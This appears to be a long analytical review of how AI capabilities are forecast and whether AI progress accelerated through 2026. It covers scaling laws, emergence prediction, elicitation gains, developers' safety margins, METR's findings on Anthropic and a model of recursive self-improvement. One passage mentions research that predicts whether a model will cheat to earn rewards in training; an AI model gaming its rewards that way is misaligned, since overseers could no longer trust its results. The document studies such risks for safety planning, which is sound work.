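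OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the formula averages the logarithms of pass rates. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the average is unusable if a small model never solves one of the problems. More attempts don't always fix this. If a model's true pass rate is one in 100,000, then 1,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing a success. A model that fails all 1,000 times might have a pass rate of one in 10,000, one in a billion or zero, and each would lead to a different forecast. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

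This restriction seriously limits the forecasts' value for safety. They cover abilities that much smaller models already had to some degree, but a warning would be most useful for an ability that no smaller model has shown. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remain hard to predict, citing GPT-4's unexpected success on the Hindsight Neglect task.

### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues wanted to predict benchmark results as well as loss. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the average share of wrong answers, Err, depends on the loss L roughly as follows:

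Err(L) = ε − m × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, m and γ are fitted to the data. As the loss L falls, e^(−γL) grows and the error drops further below ε. The researchers first predicted a large model's loss from its compute, then predicted its error from that loss. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, they predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using runs that took a twentieth of the compute.

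Their forecasts for single tasks were much worse. The table gives the relative errors for three versions of that model, each trained on a different collection of web text and other data.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

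If a model actually gets 30% of the questions wrong, a relative error of 80% means the forecast is off by 24 percentage points. The forecast of the average is more accurate because forecasts that are too high on some tasks cancel out forecasts that are too low on others, but this doesn't help someone worried about a particular ability. Even the accuracy of the average forecast depended on including the largest model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left that model out, the relative error for the RedPajama version rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

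Gadre's team had also selected its 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model beat chance by ten points. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, followed no trend, varied too much to show a clear trend, or rose suddenly. Small details could change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores moved up and down in Gadre's experiments but followed a regular curve in another team's. Both teams had trained models on C4, but they had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

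The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate. The models were small, so some tasks were too hard for them. Lourie and colleagues also counted a task as predictable only if it closely followed one simple kind of curve. They counted sudden S-shaped rises as failures, although a more flexible method might forecast some of them.

Later methods have made smaller errors. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute, because errors compound when one prediction depends on another. Their formula resembles OpenAI's:

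−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. Their forecasts on 12 benchmarks were off by two points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to extend the curves instead of choosing a formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve.

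These are good results, but Krajewski's team extrapolated only a short way. Their largest test model used 6.7 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, whereas OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of 1,000. Krajewski's team also fitted the curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance. Like OpenAI and Gadre's team, they were forecasting how an ability would grow after it had appeared.

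### Forecasts from many public models

Most outsiders can't afford to train a long series of models, so some use the published scores of existing ones. In 2024, Owen fitted S-shaped curves relating public models' scores to their training compute. But developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, and a single curve for all of them doesn't account for this.

Ruan's team collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which alone accounted for nearly 80%, is roughly an average of all eight scores. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

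In simplified form, their forecast uses two equations:

S = θ × log C + ν

log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β × S + α

S stands for a model's three component scores, C is its training compute, and Y is its score on a harder task. Each model family has its own θ and ν, because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so researchers can estimate them from all the models together.

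They fitted the equations to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The forecasts were accurate on four tasks from Wei's list of emergent abilities, even though many of the weaker models scored poorly on them. Forecasts from compute alone were much less accurate. In May 2024, they also published predictions for models that did not yet exist. By September they had checked these against 20 new models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions matched the results well. Their claim to have predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent has less support, because they tested only GPT-4 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the other.

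This method is better at inferring an unmeasured ability from known scores than at forecasting future models, because a new family's θ and ν are unknown until someone has run several benchmarks on at least some of its models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* and predict from the release date instead. They tested six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. For the best models of their time, forecasts based directly on compute had a typical error of 12 points, compared with 8 points when they used the release date to predict Ruan's first component and that component to predict the benchmark score.

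A model's release date predicts its abilities well because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But forecasting from release dates means assuming that progress will continue at its past pace. If progress speeds up, models will gain abilities earlier than predicted, at the time when developers most need accurate forecasts.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) checked how long such forecasts stay valid, using results from about 7,000 models. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below after post-training. They compared this ceiling with the scores of models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two points of 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the ceiling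 kept rising, and more than the expected 2% of new models exceeded the earlier estimate.

A ceiling set far too high would also pass this test, because 100% of models would be below it, which is only two points from 98%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises ceilings that are too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. But these comparisons over time included only new models in the same range of compute as the old ones, so the results support forecasts within that range but not for models trained with more compute than any before.

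### Abilities that no current model shows

The methods above need at least some models that can do the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when an ability would appear using only models that lacked it.

They assume, as Du's team did, that a model does no better than chance until its pre-training loss falls below a threshold E. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task raises the threshold, so that weaker models can do it, and that more examples raise it further. The relationship follows a curve:

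E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and c are fitted constants. The researchers measure the threshold for several values of D and extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the strongest versions from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table converts their results into time at two rates of growth in training compute. Pimpale's team cite a doubling about every nine months, and in 2023 Anthropic reported a tenfold rise each year for the largest models.

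| Benchmark | How far ahead in compute | Warning if compute doubles every nine months | Warning if compute rises tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3-fold | 19 months | 8 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9-fold | 18 months | 7 months |
| CoLA, on whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3-fold | 11 months | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9-fold | 8 months | 3 months |

An error of 0.1 in loss can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check this prediction because no Llama 2 model is that large. Loss falls by only 0.15 between 70 billion and 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 may put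 the predicted model size off by a factor of two or more.

Another drawback is that using the method to predict a dangerous ability would require a developer to collect training examples of the harmful task and deliberately teach it to a model. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

Researchers can also look for warning signs while a model is training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method that predicts when a skill will appear during a training run. In a test on ten new runs with a different set-up, the skill appeared within the predicted interval every time. The method also raised no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the skill could not appear. Both samples are small, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%. According to *Understanding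 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, another method predicts whether a model will later cheat to earn rewards in training. Given one run in which a model goes on to cheat and one in which it doesn't, the method ranks them correctly 82% of the time. But a warning during training comes late, since the run may end within weeks or months.

Even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score would not show how much harm a model could do. Researchers can study this with trials in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such trials can take months, while new model versions appear from week to week. It proposes using past trials to learn which benchmark scores correlate with real harm, then running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted harm passes a set limit.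 The plan is sensible, but it depends on the relationship between scores and harm staying the same for new models.

Some dangerous behaviour is too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, a test with 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of revealing it, but ten million requests from users would produce it about ten times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce the behaviour and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more requests. The forecast assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, which is doubtful if attackers invent new kinds of request.

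### Gains after training

A developer that correctly predicts what a new model can do on the day it is finished may still underestimate what the model will do a year later. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of later improvement:

- tools, such as a web browser
- better prompts
- scaffolding, meaning software that organises the model's work into steps and lets it act on the results
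- generating many answers and selecting the best
- producing new data for fine-tuning

One comparison of post-training improvements estimated how much extra training compute would have given the same gain. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These estimates are rough because they come from published results on different tasks, not new experiments. Still, a fivefold gain is further ahead than Snell's team managed to forecast. Even if a forecast is right about the trained model, a cheap improvement could bring the ability forward by a whole model generation.

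Pimpale and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and edit files. It solved about 33%, while the best public scaffold using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%. This 29-point gap is more than three times the typical error of their best forecasting method. In early 2025, they therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with simple scaffolds and 87% with the best ones. They warned that both might be too low because they had not allowed for growth in the compute that models use to answer.

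How much post-training adds depends on the ability. Zhang and colleagues found that after pre-training alone, many models were close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions.

Some later gains are predictable. Ruan's team forecast how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models by measuring how much it helped weaker ones. Krajewski's team forecast the share of programming problems that a model would solve at least once in a given number of attempts, with an average error of about three points. Both forecasts extrapolated the effect of a known technique, which isn't possible for techniques that don't exist yet.

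A safety test done only once, before release, may be out of date within months if users get more out of the model than the testers did. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can then add safeguards or withdraw access, but a developer that has published the parameters cannot.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

Developers deal with this in two ways. They leave a margin between a model's test results and the level they consider dangerous, and they repeat the tests. The margin has to be large enough to cover everything that could happen before the next test:

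Margin ≥ gain from new training + gain from better elicitation + error in the test

On the benchmark from an earlier example, scores rise by ten points with every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer repeats its full tests after every fourfold increase in compute, new training can add six points between tests. Better elicitation equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute adds another seven. The developer therefore needs a margin of at least 13 points, or 19 if better elicitation is equivalent to a 20-fold increase, plus an allowance for test error.

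Anthropic once had a rule of this kind. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company would do a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one, or if effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, had risen more than fourfold. The critic complained that Anthropic promised to check these conditions only "routinely", without a fixed schedule. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) allowed the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that would require them.

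Anthropic had stated that it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But in an exchange under the post, an employee who works on testing its safety claims said that the testers had fallen well short of what the model could do, and that the model was so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to close the gap. This defence is reasonable while models are far from dangerous, but as they get closer, the same weakness in testing could lead to the wrong decision.

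Anthropic's current policy puts more emphasis on regular reporting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly available models, and on internal models if they pose significant additional risks. This is better than testing only before release, because each report gives the company a chance to reassess older models in light of new techniques. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of these reports.

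Google DeepMind also combines margins with repeated tests. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level of ability. A model would pass these evaluations well before that level, leaving "an adequate safety buffer" between rounds of testing. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels, which makes the exact date of reaching them less important.

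Phrases such as "sufficiently far away" and "adequate" leave the size of the margin to the company's judgement. Some judgement is unavoidable, because nobody knows how much the next elicitation technique will improve performance. But a company could publish the margin it used and the gains it assumed, so that outsiders could compare them with what users later achieved.

### Scheduling safeguards in advance

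Forecasts are good enough to schedule safeguards if a developer is willing to start early enough. Suppose again that an ability becomes dangerous at 70 points, that scores rise by ten points a year, and that safeguards take 18 months to build. With a perfect forecast, the developer could wait until a model reached 55 points. If the forecast may be wrong by eight points, the typical error of Pimpale's best method, the developer should start at 47. If later elicitation could add another seven points, the developer should start at 40. If it could instead add 29 points, as better scaffolds did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer should start at 18.

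If models already show an ability in part, developers can schedule safeguards in advance, as long as they plan for the earliest plausible date for the full ability rather than the most likely one. They will sometimes finish safeguards years before anyone needs them.

This calculation is impossible for an ability that current models lack, because there is no rate of improvement to extend from a score of zero. Fine-tuning tests are the most direct substitute. If compute grew tenfold a year, these tests would have given three to eight months' warning on the four benchmarks that Snell's team studied, far less than the 18 months in the example. With slower growth, they would have given just about enough warning on two of the four. A developer that waits for a reliable forecast of such an ability will probably start work on the safeguards too late, so it has to begin without knowing when, or whether,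 the ability will arrive.

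## Whether progress over time has sped up

By most measures, AI progress sped up in about 2024. Whether it sped up again in 2026 is less certain, because the strongest evidence comes from inside one company, which has kept much of it secret.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Early models fail nearly all of it, and a few years later every new model passes nearly all of it. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In essence, it assumes:

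Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from benchmark scores. This allows an old model and a new one to be compared on the same scale even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as models in between were tested on some of each.

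| Leading model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI calculated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The 16 points in the last row are too close to these estimates to count as a second speed-up.

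GPT-4 may account for part of the contrast. It led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. If GPT-4 was unusually advanced for its time, the best score would have risen slowly while other models caught up, making later progress look fast by comparison.

A more formal test gives similar results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a curve that keeps getting steeper, and checked how well each predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The paper attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

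The index has weaknesses. A point has no natural meaning, so going from 150 to 160 is as much progress as going from 130 to 140 only by definition. Also, most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score, which are the tasks developers can most easily train a model on.

The best score across all companies can also start to rise faster when no single company's progress has sped up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Throughout that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. For example, if one company starts with a revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year,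 and another starts with a revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Similarly, the best ECI score would start to rise faster if a company that improves slowly lost the lead to one that had always improved faster.

### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same set. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

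P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length, measured in a person's working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself often takes much less time. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks of up to four hours.

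| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it revised its tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 17-fold a year. Later estimates from several groups are closer to four months, or eightfold a year. Some of the difference may come from a correction METR made in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and some from the choice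 of starting date. A later start leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusually good model affects the result more.

The speed-up was hard to see from one year to the next. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) compares o1, which had a time horizon of 41 minutes, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 2 hours 53 minutes a year later. That is a fourfold rise, only slightly more than the old trend of 3.3-fold a year. The newsletter mainly argues that most users had stopped noticing progress because older models already answered everyday questions well and the gains were mostly in programming.

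By mid-2026 the measure was no longer useful for the most capable models. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current suite has too few tasks long enough to show where the best models begin to fail. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and is consistent with a horizon that kept doubling every four months or one that grew faster or slower.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tracks a similar trend for hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that two models released that year had exceeded the trend set by earlier ones. It also put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 80% success at 4.2 months, so the speed-up does not depend on using a 50% success threshold. The two models' results could reflect a jump, a steeper trend, or luck, and only later models can show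 which. Because hacking draws heavily on programming, AISI's trend and METR's are not independent evidence.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

Late in 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models on its internal codebase. Since perplexity is e^L, log-perplexity is the loss, L. Pachocki proposes it as a shared measure on which developers could base limits on development.

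| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI tested on open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
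| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Log-perplexity fell unevenly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a better score for the larger GPT-4.5. Log-perplexity then dropped steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. The ECI rose by more than 20 points during the flat stretch, so most of that progress must have come from outside pre-training, mainly from the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged.

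The series therefore does not show the 2024 speed-up, but it is evidence of a second one in 2026. Pachocki attributes the recent drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the old tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 90. If the new one splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has an average loss of 1.00, so it looks worse. This could hide some progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the drop in 2026 look more like a break than it was. The philosopher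 Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. thezvi doubts this but reports that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out data.

Microsoft's figure is easier to compare because it used OpenAI's data and tokenizer. It got 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft suggested that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so the result doesn't depend on the number of tokens.

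It is also hard to say how much progress a given fall in loss represents, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss, or floor. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with compute at the exponent used earlier, −0.05, then the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to using about 115 times as much compute if the floor is 0.20, and about 9,000 times as much if it is 0.50. As models approach the floor, progress measured by loss will also appear to slow, even if abilities are growing faster.

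Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a better product either. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites researchers at Google DeepMind, who object that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. In a later post, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one person's preference, so it is weak evidence about the pace of progress.

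### How much research AI does

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their own research AI now does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, according to the company, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change in stages. At first, people copied chatbot output into their code. Agents later edited whole files, and they now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In September, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this figure, so it depends partly on how they judge their own work.

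OpenAI's figures are more detailed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers clearly value the help. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

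These numbers measure how much work AI does, and a company can automate a lot of work without improving its models any faster. If AI writes four-fifths of the code but researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, progress may hardly speed up. Heavier use of AI also costs more, and some of that use may go to experiments that people would once have rejected.

Surveys have a similar problem. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, which relied partly on a survey of staff who used the company's models. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely.

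Before METR's next report, Anthropic had measured no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, although its automation figures might suggest a greater speed-up.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR then looked for a change in output. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models and records of training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its report, published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

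The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the AECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years before it.

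METR's baseline period falls almost entirely after the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so this comparison starts from an already fast rate of progress. If both findings are right, Anthropic's models were improving more than three times as fast in 2026 as the best models were in 2023. This figure is only a rough guide because it multiplies speed-ups measured on two indexes with different scales.

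METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's uncertain estimate as about 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled, that estimate implies Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

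Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. The two figures can both be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast.

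Whether progress appears to have sped up depends largely on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR got 1.9 after adding newer models, including three that finished training between July and October. The comparison is fair only if METR dated all the models the same way. If it dated older models by release and newer ones by the end of training, the newer ones would appear too early and the rise too steep.

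*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German copy of the opening of METR's report, lists several other ways in which METR says it could be wrong. METR may have overestimated the speed-up because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, because factors other than AI helped Anthropic's research, or because the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the speed-up, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory.

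Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

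The secrecy makes METR's independence important. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, though hosted by Anthropic, thought the company's public risk report of August understated the acceleration then under way. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

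METR's report is stronger evidence about Anthropic than the company's earlier finding of no sustained doubling, because METR had newer data and measured the models' results as well as how busy the company's agents were. The report does not establish a speedup in the rest of the industry. The best ECI score was still rising at about its old rate in September 2026, and OpenAI attributes only a small part of its recent pre-training gains to automation. Anthropic may have sped up while the best public models, which come from several companies, continued on their old trend. It may also have kept its fastest progress unreleased, in which case a public index will show it only later.

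### Whether faster research feeds on itself

Economists who study growth have a simple model for the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and R the amount of research effort. Then:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant θ sets the general pace. The exponent λ measures the return to having more researchers work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as software gets better.

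Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research on the same machines, so R = cA, where c is a constant. Putting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = θc^λ × A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θc^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (λ/β > 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth becomes explosive. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, each improvement still helps with the next, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty, and the growth rate falls.

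Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the case where β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ/β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 13.5 months | 19.2 months | 77 months |
| 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.20 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 46 months |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 93 months. No real process can do this, so some limit that the equation leaves out would stop it. But the rows differ little at first. After two doublings, the explosive case is only three months ahead of the slowing one, so a researcher with noisy data could easily confuse them.

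Nobody has measured λ/β for large AI models with any precision. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it for computer chess, where programs have improved steadily for decades, and got 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Taken at face value, this means slowing growth, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, so the estimate doesn't rule out explosive growth. Chess programs may also be a poor guide to the returns from research on large models.

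The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, a constraint that would tend to slow the loop. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million fast researchers who share a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for them. If research effort depends equally on labour and experiment compute, then R is proportional to the square root of A when the number of chips is fixed, and λ/β has to exceed 2 for growth to become explosive. That threshold may be too high, because more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, and better judgement about which experiments to run saves compute too.

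METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no significant ones for the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. But its view changed several times as it learned more, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

METR's doubled rate doesn't show whether the loop is explosive. The equation describes a company where AI does all the research, but Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, with signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. A good assistant could double the pace once without raising it further. If there were a loop, the rate would keep rising as the models improve. METR has seen some signs of this, but one year of data from one company is too little to establish it.

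Projections of how fast AI will automate research are equally uncertain. thezvi quotes Todd's projection, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But AI probably took over the easiest parts first, and the last tasks that need people could delay the rest for a long time.

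### Possible jumps in 2026

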